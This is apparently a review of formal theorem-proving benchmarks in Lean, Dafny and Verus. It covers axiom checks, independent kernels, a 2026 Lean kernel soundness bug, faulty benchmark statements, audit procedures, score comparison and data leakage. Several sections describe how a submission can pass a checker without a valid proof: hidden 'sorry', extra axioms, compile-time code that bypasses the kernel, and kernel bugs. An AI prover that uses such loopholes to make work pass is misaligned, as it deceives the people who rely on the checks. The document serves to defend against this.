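The editor shows its usual check marks beside `five_lt_six` because that theorem does follow from `helper`. The last line reports `sorryAx`, which reveals the gap in `helper`.

A complete Lean proof should depend on no axioms beyond the three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If it uses any other axiom, the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom. An axiom with `_native` in its name means the proof relies on the result of a compiled program. External checkers cannot repeat that computation, so a benchmark needs a rule on whether to allow such proofs. rocq-mcp also keeps a list of permitted axioms, which includes the standard ones for classical logic and real numbers.

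The list of axioms a proof depends on can change between Lean versions even if the proof stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem that used two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in Lean 4.36.0, because the newer release used a different library proof for one step. This doesn't affect a benchmark that allows all three, but one that forbids `Classical.choice` has to fix the Lean version.

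The axiom report also comes from the same Lean process that compiled the submission. Code that runs during compilation can add a theorem without the kernel checking it, and the report may not show this.

### Replaying the finished proof

A program called lean4checker closes this gap by running each stored proof through Lean's kernel again. Because it uses the same kernel, it repeats any mistake that kernel makes. An independent kernel, such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is unlikely to contain the same mistake.

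Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels, including con-leche, and `lake check --paranoid` runs them all. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, and a bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so the developers also produced a Rust version called con-ron. con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so running time is no reason to skip this step for ordinary benchmark solutions. De Moura acknowledges that the current method doesn't scale to projects of tens of millions of lines.

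### The corresponding rules for Dafny and Verus

In Dafny and Verus, the judge has to apply the same checks to the source code. The simplest way to protect the specification is to have the model fill gaps in the original file, as the vericoding harness does. If the model returns a whole file, the harness has to compare the preconditions, the postconditions and every function they mention with the original. When the task is to restore hints, as in DafnyBench, the harness also has to compare the executable code.

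Unproved steps and new axioms both appear here as assumptions in the program text. The harness should reject `assume` statements, lemmas without proofs, and annotations that switch off verification or make the verifier trust a function's body. A parser finds these more reliably than a text search, which can flag a comment or miss a form that nobody listed. The harness also needs a rule on whether a method may omit its termination proof, since a method that never returns cannot violate its postcondition.

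Neither tool normally produces a finished proof that a small kernel could replay. The closest substitute is to re-verify the whole file from scratch, with fixed versions of the verifier and solver. This doesn't protect against a bug in the translation or in Z3.

### The 2026 bug in Lean's kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple arithmetic procedure. An AI had helped to produce the disproof. It contained no `sorry` and Lean accepted it, but it was not a valid proof.

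*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the developers' account, traces the error to nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. An example is a tree whose node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler auxiliary one. In some cases the conversion dropped a parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression in its place. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of a contradiction, and so of any theorem. The mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean source could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean rejects the invalid expression, so a submission had to include code that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

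Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the bug on July 28. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it that day. The kernel now checks the expressions it used to skip, and a later change makes it reject a wider class of suspicious definitions.

The release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledge that comparator gave no protection against the bug fixed in that release when it used only the official kernel. It had done better against a bug fixed a week earlier, because that bug required malicious code in the same process as the kernel and comparator keeps the two apart (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

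Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, but only in a week-old version with an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's account, two days later, gives some evidence for their value. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find further mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Selsam found these mistakes through a deliberate search, not in real submissions, but they show that a second kernel can catch what the first misses.

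One extra kernel may not be enough. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more ways to prove a contradiction, all of which Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models. In one case, nanoda accepted the false proof. Another depended on a counter in Lean's runtime and did not affect kernels built without it. Judges therefore need several up-to-date kernels that share as little code as possible.

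De Moura's account doesn't mention any benchmark result that depended on the Collatz bug. Such a result seems unlikely, because ordinary proofs don't contain the kind of code the bug required. But the sample configuration in comparator's documentation leaves nanoda switched off, so a harness that copied it would have had no second kernel. Rerunning stored solutions through the current kernels would show whether any results were affected. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track nanoda's updates daily to keep lean-eval current.

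### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard uses them as the main example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which explains what a reader may conclude from that phrase. Buzzard considers Lean code important evidence, but only after someone has answered four questions about it:

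1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect any of them to fail. Some claims already fail the first question, because about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. The three papers it withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

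Reading the statement can take a long time. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A successful proof is evidence against mistakes that make the theorem false, but it would not reveal a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

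Compiling a proof can be difficult too. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling it. He would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also looked for cheating by having an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent returned only about 100 lines. Since the kernel bugs of 2026 required unusual code, this is an easy way to decide where to look first.

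Even four good answers do not show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not follow the written proof. Such a mismatch matters for tasks like ProofNet's proof translation, but not for benchmarks where the model is given a formal statement to prove formally.

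The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through all these checks in November 2026. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so none of its definitions had been altered. The complete proof passed nanoda in under half an hour. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then certified that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Experts had vetted that statement long before, which is not true of most benchmark statements.

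## Finding wrong and weak statements in the benchmarks

A proof can pass every check on the submission and still mean little if the benchmark's statement is wrong. A false statement has no proof, so it lowers every score. A statement that is weaker than the original problem, or whose hypotheses contradict each other, is too easy to prove and raises scores.

### How a statement goes wrong

In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, show what this does to a problem from FormalMath, a suite of 5,560 Lean problems. The problem compares the set M of all numbers a² + 1 with the set N of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. With a new name, the Lean version reads:

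```lean
theorem M_inside_N :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a ^ 2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b ^ 2 - 4 * b + 5} := by
  sorry
```

For b = 1, 2 and 3, the last expression should be 2, 1 and 2, but Lean evaluates b² − 4b as 0 in all three cases, so it gets 5 each time. The number 2 is then in M but not in N, so the statement is false and no prover can solve the task.

Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect, because anything follows from a contradiction. A CombiBench problem concerns an infinite periodic word whose smallest period is N. An early translation expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 changes nothing, so Lean counts 0 as a period of every word. With these hypotheses, slightly simplified, one can prove that 1 equals 2:

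```lean
theorem nonsense (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) (hN : 2 < N)
    (hmin : ∀ M : ℕ, M < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W M) :
    1 = 2 := by
  exact (hmin 0 (by omega) (fun x => by simp)).elim
```

A statement can also be too easy because part of the goal is missing. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. A widely used miniF2F version, slightly rewritten here, contains only the inequality:

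```lean
theorem triangle_sides {x y z : ℝ}
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z)
    (hxy : z < x + y) (hxz : y < x + z) (hyz : x < y + z) :
    x^2 * y * (x - y) + y^2 * z * (y - z)
      + z^2 * x * (z - x) ≥ 0 := by
  sorry
```

A faithful version would also require a proof that equality holds exactly when all three sides are equal. The vericoding task that an empty list satisfied has the same kind of weakness.

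Dropping a condition from a theorem's conclusion makes it easier to prove, but dropping a hypothesis makes the theorem cover more cases, so it may become harder to prove or false. Another early CombiBench statement was that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints, but it omitted the hypothesis that the points are distinct. That made it false, because if all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint.

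Omitting a hypothesis makes a problem harder, though Ammanamanchi and colleagues generally describe it as making the problem easier. Their main example, a ProofNet exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space, also isn't a serious fault. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which they consider essential, but the result holds in every vector space because every subspace has a complement, so the Lean statement is true and more general than the exercise.

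### The 2026 audit of five suites

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for faults in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, a suite of 325 competition and textbook problems. They wrote automatic checkers in Lean and ran them on 13 published versions of these suites.

Most of the checkers look for operations with a hidden special case. When a checker finds `a - b` on natural numbers, it uses Lean's automatic tactics to try to prove `b ≤ a` from the hypotheses, and it issues a warning if they fail. Similar checks cover division, because Lean defines division by 0 to give 0, and square roots and logarithms outside their usual domains. Three other checkers look for more serious faults. One tries small values in search of a counterexample, one tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and one flags axioms in the problem files.

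| Suite | Problems | All findings | Counted as proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMath Lite | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet# | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| All 13 versions | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Most of the 4,833 findings are only warnings, and many problems appear in several versions, so the total is not a count of errors. An unguarded subtraction, for example, is harmless if the result can't be negative for a reason that the tactics missed. A language model that read the surrounding code dismissed 150 of 427 ProverBench warnings, although the figure of 427 doesn't match the 370 findings in the main results.

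Half of the 398 proven faults are axioms in ProverBench files, which give provers a shortcut but need not be false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' printed example, that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, is true. In FormalMath, the proven faults affect at most 2.5% of the problems, but the checkers can't detect a missing part of the goal, so the true share of faulty statements is probably higher.

The audit divides faults into three categories, each with a different remedy:

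- **Fidelity faults** are mistranslations, such as a missing hypothesis, the wrong type of number or the wrong Mathlib concept. Someone has to correct the statement.
- **Evaluation loopholes** let the harness accept a bad proof. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug involving the tactic `apply?` could make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it.
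- **Maintenance faults** arise as Lean and Mathlib change and as copies of a suite diverge. This category also includes errors in the original problems.

To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable statements from four of the suites and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. The faults had therefore lowered these small provers' scores only slightly, but would have lowered a stronger prover's scores more. Pass rates fell on ProofNet#, which repairs weakened ProofNet statements, though the audit gives no figures for that drop.

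### The 2025 review of miniF2F

A person comparing each statement with its source can find the simplifications that automatic checkers miss. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) did this for all 488 miniF2F problems and found errors in about 40% of the formal statements. They classed 16 as unprovable, 88 as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified.

Thirteen of the 16 unprovable statements are in the test half. A sound prover therefore can't score above 94.7% on the original 244 test problems, so the recent scores of 99.6% and 100% must come from versions with at least some corrections.

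The 40% figure reflects a strict standard. In one problem labelled "excessively simplified", the task is to find the distance between the two points where a parabola meets a line. The old version gives the points as pairs of coordinates, and the new one defines them through sets in the plane, but the mathematics is the same. The old version of another problem assumed that the denominators of three fractions are not 0. Ospanov and colleagues removed these assumptions because they aren't in the competition problem. On paper, though, writing a fraction implies that its denominator isn't 0. In Lean, the prover now has to rule out three cases that exist only because Lean gives 1/0 a value.

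Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions of miniF2F. In miniF2F-v2s, the English and Lean statements match and include the answer. In miniF2F-v2c, the statements follow the original competition more closely, so the prover often has to find the answer or choose it from a list. As in PutnamBench, someone has to check that a proposed answer doesn't just restate the question.

The results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the test half show both kinds of distortion. The last two rows follow from the published percentages:

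| Problems, by fault in the original | Number | Solved, original | Solved, v2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| All others | 146 | 106 | 105 |
| Total | 244 | 179 (73.4%) | 166 (68.1%) |

The corrections let this prover solve five more problems, but it no longer solved 17 that had been too easy, so its score fell by only five points. The score of Goedel-V2, the strongest prover in the review, fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on v2s and to 72.5% on v2c. Its net loss on v2s was 19 problems, and only two of these belong to the three faulty groups. Ospanov and colleagues don't explain the rest.

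Corrected statements raised scores when the system started from English. Kimina's translation model and Goedel-V2 together solved 49.2% of the original test problems, under a rule that gave no credit for proving an oversimplified version. They solved 69.7% of the problems in v2s.

The corrected suite also has faults. Ospanov and colleagues print a multiple-choice problem whose options in English include 0, 1 and log₂ 5, while the options in Lean are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The 2026 audit also reports three counterexamples in each of the two corrected versions, but Ospanov and colleagues report that every statement has a proof. Both reports can be true only if the two groups examined different files.

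### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

Careful experts make such mistakes as well. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements for the main results of 50 Annals papers published since 2020. They first rated all 207 papers from that period by how hard the main theorem would be to state with Mathlib, from 1 (every definition exists) to 5 (the definitions would be a major research project). They chose 36 papers at level 1, 11 at level 2 and three at level 3. The set therefore underrepresents fields such as Lie theory, where Mathlib lacks basic definitions.

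People with experience in both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviewed every statement. Claude Fable 5 then audited each one, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt included the paper and encouraged the models to test special cases and to look for an easy proof or disproof, since either would suggest a mistake. The results were:

- For 32 papers, the models found nothing of mathematical significance.
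- For 11 papers, they found mistakes in the formalization, all of which had survived the human review.
- For seven papers, they found that the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it.

The missing assumptions were mostly trivial. For example, a theorem about random polynomials fails for degree 2, and another result needs a set to be nonempty. A specialist would take these conditions for granted, but a Lean statement that copied the paper word for word would be unprovable. Browning and colleagues fixed everything before the release and, as of October, knew of no further errors.

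The set has been part of lean-eval since August 17, 2026. By October 2, entrants had proved 40 of the 50 theorems:

| Entrant | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Axiom Prover | 40 |
| "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol" (the Humanfia team) | 34 |
| NEAR AI, with DeepSeek V4 | 33 |
| Tau | 23 |
| Midas | 20 |

As elsewhere on lean-eval, the ranking compares teams rather than models. The proofs cover 28 of the 36 theorems at level 1, all 11 at level 2 and one of the three at level 3, so a theorem that is harder to state isn't necessarily harder to prove. The proofs also show that at least 40 of the statements are true, but they don't show that those statements are as strong as the published theorems.

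### Corrections in Formal Conjectures

Errors are a greater risk for open problems, because nobody has a proof that would expose a false statement. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collects such problems in Lean, along with solved ones. Browning and colleagues counted 511 merged corrections and 3,604 statements in the collection on October 2, 2026. That is about one correction for every seven statements, but it isn't an error rate, since one statement may need several corrections.

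The project's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), counts differently. It gives a total of 7,559 statements, including tests and supporting lemmas, and classifies 291 corrected faults:

| Cause | Faults |
|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source, for example with a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis | 140 |
| Misunderstanding Lean's types or operations | 103 |
| Leaving out a convention that the source took for granted | 23 |
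| An error in the source | 16 |
| Misplaced brackets and similar slips | 9 |

The frequency of faults is clearer from an audit of one fixed set of 100 statements, which found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of these were still at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable and three were too weak. The best system tested, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean, solved 68 of a possible 96. Half of the set is tests, textbook results and supporting lemmas, so the error rate for research problems alone could be higher.

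### An audit procedure

Suppose a theorem has hypotheses H(x) and conclusion C(x). An auditor can test it in four steps, the first two of which are attempts to prove these formulas:

$$\neg\,\forall x\,\bigl(H(x)\Rightarrow C(x)\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\,\neg H(x)$$

| Step | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Try to prove the negation | False statements | Weak statements, contradictory hypotheses, and false statements whose disproof is hard |
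| Try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses | Statements that hold only because no case satisfies the hypotheses | Missing goals, and extra assumptions that are consistent |
| Test small cases | Errors at 0, for empty sets or for equal points; definitions that fit nothing or too much | Errors in larger cases, and misreadings that the tester shares |
| Have a second reader compare with the source | Missing goals, added assumptions and wrong concepts | Errors in the source, and Lean conventions that the reader doesn't know |

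An auditor can find false statements by trying to prove their negations. This should be done with a strong prover, since simple tactics find only simple counterexamples. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly attempts to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and most of the results that people then inspect reveal mistranslations. Aleph Prover's 28 corrections to PutnamBench also came from attempts to solve the problems. The auditor should try to prove the original statement too, because a surprisingly short proof may mean that it is too weak.

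A statement can be false even when a search for a disproof fails. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on statistical learning theory in Lean, an AI agent missed three false statements in several rounds of checking. It kept leaving a `sorry` and proposing larger rewrites of the proof until people constructed counterexamples. Repeated failure to prove a statement is therefore a good reason to check the statement again.

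A successful disproof also needs checking against the source. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, Adamczewski (2026) acknowledges testing models on 492 AI-formalized conjectures about integer sequences without rechecking the translations. A reader on SeqFan, a mailing list about integer sequences, pointed out that one claimed disproof had confused two sequences.

Failing to derive a contradiction from a statement's hypotheses is weak evidence that they are consistent. A concrete example that satisfies all of them proves that they are. For the CombiBench problem, anyone who tried to construct a word with smallest period 3 would have found that the Lean version of the condition ruled it out.

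**Testing small cases.** This works especially well for new definitions. Formal Conjectures once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients like this:

```lean
def HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of the variable. The coefficients of powers above the degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfies the definition. Trying to prove that x + 1 satisfies it would have exposed the mistake immediately. The corrected version covers only powers up to the degree. Formal Conjectures now contains 2,144 test statements and encourages contributors to add tests with every new definition.

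The second reader should compare the Lean statement with the original publication rather than with the English comment beside the code, since the comment may contain the same mistake. A language model can make the first pass, but a person should confirm what it finds. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' tests on 92 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the labelled faults, but 70% of its reports were false alarms. Models can also be too lenient. When Ospanov and colleagues had a model judge the Herald system's translations of the original miniF2F problems, it accepted about 97%, while human experts accepted 63% in the test half and 70% in the validation half.

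The *Annals* audits suggest that newer models do better when they can run Lean and test special cases, though Browning and colleagues don't report the number of false alarms. Even a careful reader can miss an error in the source, as happened with the seven papers with missing assumptions. The first step may catch such an error, because the error makes the theorem false. Finding a false consequence of a statement also shows that the statement is wrong, as with the ProofNet reference about a space of sequences.

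When an auditor finds a fault, the maintainers should correct it in a new version of the suite. Formal Conjectures never changes a published snapshot and puts corrections into the next numbered release, so older scores still refer to the same statements. Because the old snapshot keeps its known faults, its maintainers should publish a list of them and the maximum score possible on that snapshot.

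## Comparing scores and choosing a benchmark

Corrected statements are one reason why two scores on the "same" suite may not be comparable. Published tables often mix scores that differ in other ways too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Prover*, list their models' results after eight attempts per problem beside other provers' results after 32, which they mark as not re-run. Before comparing two scores, a reader should check that:

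1. Both systems attempted the same version of the suite. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results on 644 Lean problems from PutnamBench, which later grew to 658 and then 672.
2. The same version of the checker judged both, under the same rules. On miniF2F, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, used Lean 4.9, while Zhu and colleagues used Lean 4.26, which has newer automatic tactics. DafnyBench began with Dafny 4.3.0, and Banerjee and colleagues used 4.11.0.
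3. Both models received the same parts of the task, such as helper lemmas, the answer to a competition problem or a proof in ordinary language.
4. Both had the same number of attempts, and neither score is a model union like the vericoding headline figures.
5. Both got the same feedback between attempts.
6. Both runs cost roughly the same. Aleph Prover's perfect PutnamBench score, for example, cost about $74 per problem.

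A different set-up can even reverse a ranking. Yao tested other models besides GPT-5.4 in both the original vericoding loop, without reasoning, and the agent set-up:

| Model | Original loop, five attempts | Agent, 10 model calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 36.6% |

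GPT-5.4-mini went from last place to second. The original loop also read only the first block of code in an answer, which affected some models more than others. 54% of Sonnet's answers contained more than one block, often a draft followed by a correction. The agent runs also cost more, with GPT-5.4's bill rising from about $24 to $65 at list prices.

### How extra attempts raise a score

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one success in eight independent tries, and an 81% chance in 32. A task that the model fails 95% of the time will therefore usually count as solved under pass@32.

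A suite's average score rises much more slowly, because tasks differ in difficulty and extra attempts don't help with a task the model can never solve. In the Coq tests by Zhou and colleagues, their agent RAIN succeeded in 36.7% of attempts with the weak model Qwen3.5-Flash. If every theorem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 99% of them, but they solved 55%. Claude Code, with the same model, succeeded in 24.2% of attempts and solved 51% of the theorems in ten. RAIN led by 12.5 points with one attempt but by 4 points with ten, so the gap between systems also depends on k. Readers can't calculate a system's pass@32 from its pass@1 without the results for each task.

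An "attempt" can also mean different amounts of work. In the table by Zhu and colleagues, each of the system's eight attempts allows up to 30 interactions, so it can interact with Lean up to 240 times per problem. Most of the pass@32 scores in the same table are for provers that write complete proofs, some with rounds of correction.

Leang and colleagues try to put such attempts on one scale. A model does more work for each new token when more text comes before it, so they estimate the work of writing a tokens after a prompt of m tokens as

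$$ma+\frac{a(a+1)}{2}$$

On PutnamBench, their prover solved 88 problems with 1,024 fresh attempts per problem, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with 184 attempts, each with three rounds of writing and correcting. Despite the difference in attempts, the estimated work is nearly equal (1.85 × 10¹¹ and 1.95 × 10¹¹) because the correction rounds have long prompts. The estimate ignores model size, so it can't replace a comparison of the computation each prover actually used.

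### Sampling error on a suite of 189 tasks

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that somebody might want a model to do, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For a score p on n tasks, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

VERINA has 189 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/189), or 3.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 43% to 57%. The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score, by a factor of √2 if the errors are independent.

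| Score | Standard error | 95% interval | Gap needed between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 1.6 points | ± 3.1 | about 4 points (8 tasks) |
| 50% | 3.6 points | ± 7.1 | about 10 points (19 tasks) |
| 85% | 2.6 points | ± 5.1 | about 7 points (14 tasks) |

In Yao's test without reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 41 of the VERINA tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 29 and Gemini 3 Flash solved 28. The one-task difference between Sonnet and Gemini is not meaningful. GPT-5.4's lead of 12 tasks over Sonnet is 6.3 percentage points, or about 1.6 standard errors, not quite enough to rule out chance.

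Both models attempted the same 189 tasks, so the results for each task could show whether GPT-5.4's lead is likely to be chance. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed help show which is better. Suppose GPT-5.4 solved b tasks that Sonnet failed, and Sonnet solved c that GPT-5.4 failed. If the models were equally good, b − c would have a standard error of about √(b + c). With b = 14 and c = 2, the lead of 12 is three standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. With b = 30 and c = 18, the lead is still 12 but only 1.7 standard errors. Readers can't run this test when developers publish only a percentage.

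These formulas don't account for near-duplicate tasks, which make a suite less informative than its size suggests. DafnyBench has many of them. The formulas also leave out the variation in a model's answers from run to run. Zhou and colleagues ran RAIN with the same model in two series of ten runs on 100 theorems and got average success rates of 89.8% and 90.9%. A one-point improvement in a single run is therefore no evidence of progress.

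### Leaked solutions

A model trained on a benchmark's solutions may remember them and score higher than it would on new tasks. Some solutions were public before the benchmark existed, as with the GitHub programs in DafnyBench. Others are published later, as when Ospanov and colleagues released proofs with their corrected miniF2F statements. The training data of any model trained since then may include those proofs.

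Solutions can also leak from one dataset to another. Some projects in CoqGym's test set are in CoqStoq's training set, so Tu and colleagues used only lemmas that are in both test sets. A prompt can contain a solution too. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gives the model everything above the chosen theorem in its file, which may include the proof of another theorem in the test. The study replaces any theorem whose proof leaks and repeats the check until no proofs leak.

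Researchers have searched training data for leaked benchmark problems. Zhu and colleagues found 16 of miniF2F's 244 test problems in their training data, and 29 of 2,137 problems across all the suites they checked. Those 16 are 6.6% of the miniF2F test set, twice the 3.3-point spread between the systems they tested themselves, so a leak of this size could decide a ranking if the problems were not removed. Ye and colleagues compared VERINA's Lean reference solutions with a large public collection of code and concluded that the solutions were new. *VeriContest* (2026), a suite of competitive-programming problems in Verus, found more overlap with public Rust files for its executable code (28.1% on average) than for its specifications and proofs. None of its 1,006 specifications or proofs had more than half its text in those files.

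Such searches can't show what a model learned after the benchmark's release. Sosso and colleagues acknowledge this for CLEVER, whose repository has been public since February 2025. They also point out that a model reciting CLEVER's reference specifications would have repeated the mistakes in them, but the models they tested rejected many of those specifications.

Another approach is to change the problems and see whether scores fall. Leang and colleagues had a model rewrite miniF2F's test problems, for example by generalizing them or changing numbers, and kept the two versions of each that differed most from the original. Every prover did worse on the rewritten problems:

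| Prover | miniF2F | Rewritten problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.8 points |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 points |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 points |

The drop is consistent with some memorization, but the new problems may simply be harder. Some may be false, because the checks only confirmed that the statements were well-formed. Leang and colleagues suggest that their provers are less sensitive to such changes because they were trained on similar rewrites, but their larger prover's score fell slightly more than Goedel's.

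The best evidence against a large contamination effect comes from problems newer than the model, like those from the Coq project Parcas. RAIN did well on these, and two other agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, scored a few points higher on Parcas than on CoqStoq, though Parcas may be easier.

### New problems, dated splits and private sets

Writing new problems is the most direct remedy. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) takes public verified programs, makes them more complicated, and uses a tool to generate the formulas to prove. Most of these formulas have never been proved. New problems lose this advantage once people publish solutions, and a split by date, like miniCTX's, has the same weakness.

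A private test set can stay useful longer. Vals AI's *ProofBench* scores models on 100 unpublished Lean theorems, and another 100 are public. The problems come from graduate exams and textbooks in subjects such as probability and algebraic geometry. Lean experts wrote the statements, and at least one other person reviewed each. A model has 40 turns to search Mathlib and run Lean, but it has no internet access and can submit only one proof.

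Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *FormalProofBench*, reported the first results in March. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 33.5% of 200 problems. By October 29, four systems had solved all 100 private problems in the current version:

| System | Solved, of 100 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | $2.70 |
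| Aleph Prover | 100 | $9.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | $0.23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99 | $0.78 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99 | $1.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | $1.79 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91 | $0.47 |
| Aristotle | 86 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | $0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | $0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 16 | $0.14 |

Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from earlier versions. In the current version, the top eight are effectively tied. A system that fails 3% of such problems would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The costs, however, differ by a factor of 40.

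Aleph Prover's 100 also came from a second run. In the first, with a limit of $75 per problem, it solved 99 and reached the limit on an exercise from a well-known algebraic geometry textbook. Three more tries at that limit failed. Logical Intelligence then asked for a limit of $500, and Aleph solved the exercise for $113. Vals AI still says that no language model has solved this problem, which can't be correct because three of them now have perfect scores.

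Aristotle worked under different conditions. It used a newer version of Lean and could write separate helper lemmas. It could also search the web, because Vals AI could not switch this off, and did so on 60 of the problems. It solved all 40 problems on which it didn't search, so it probably searched mainly when a problem was hard. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, leaves Aristotle off its chart and notes that Aristotle runs in its own harness.

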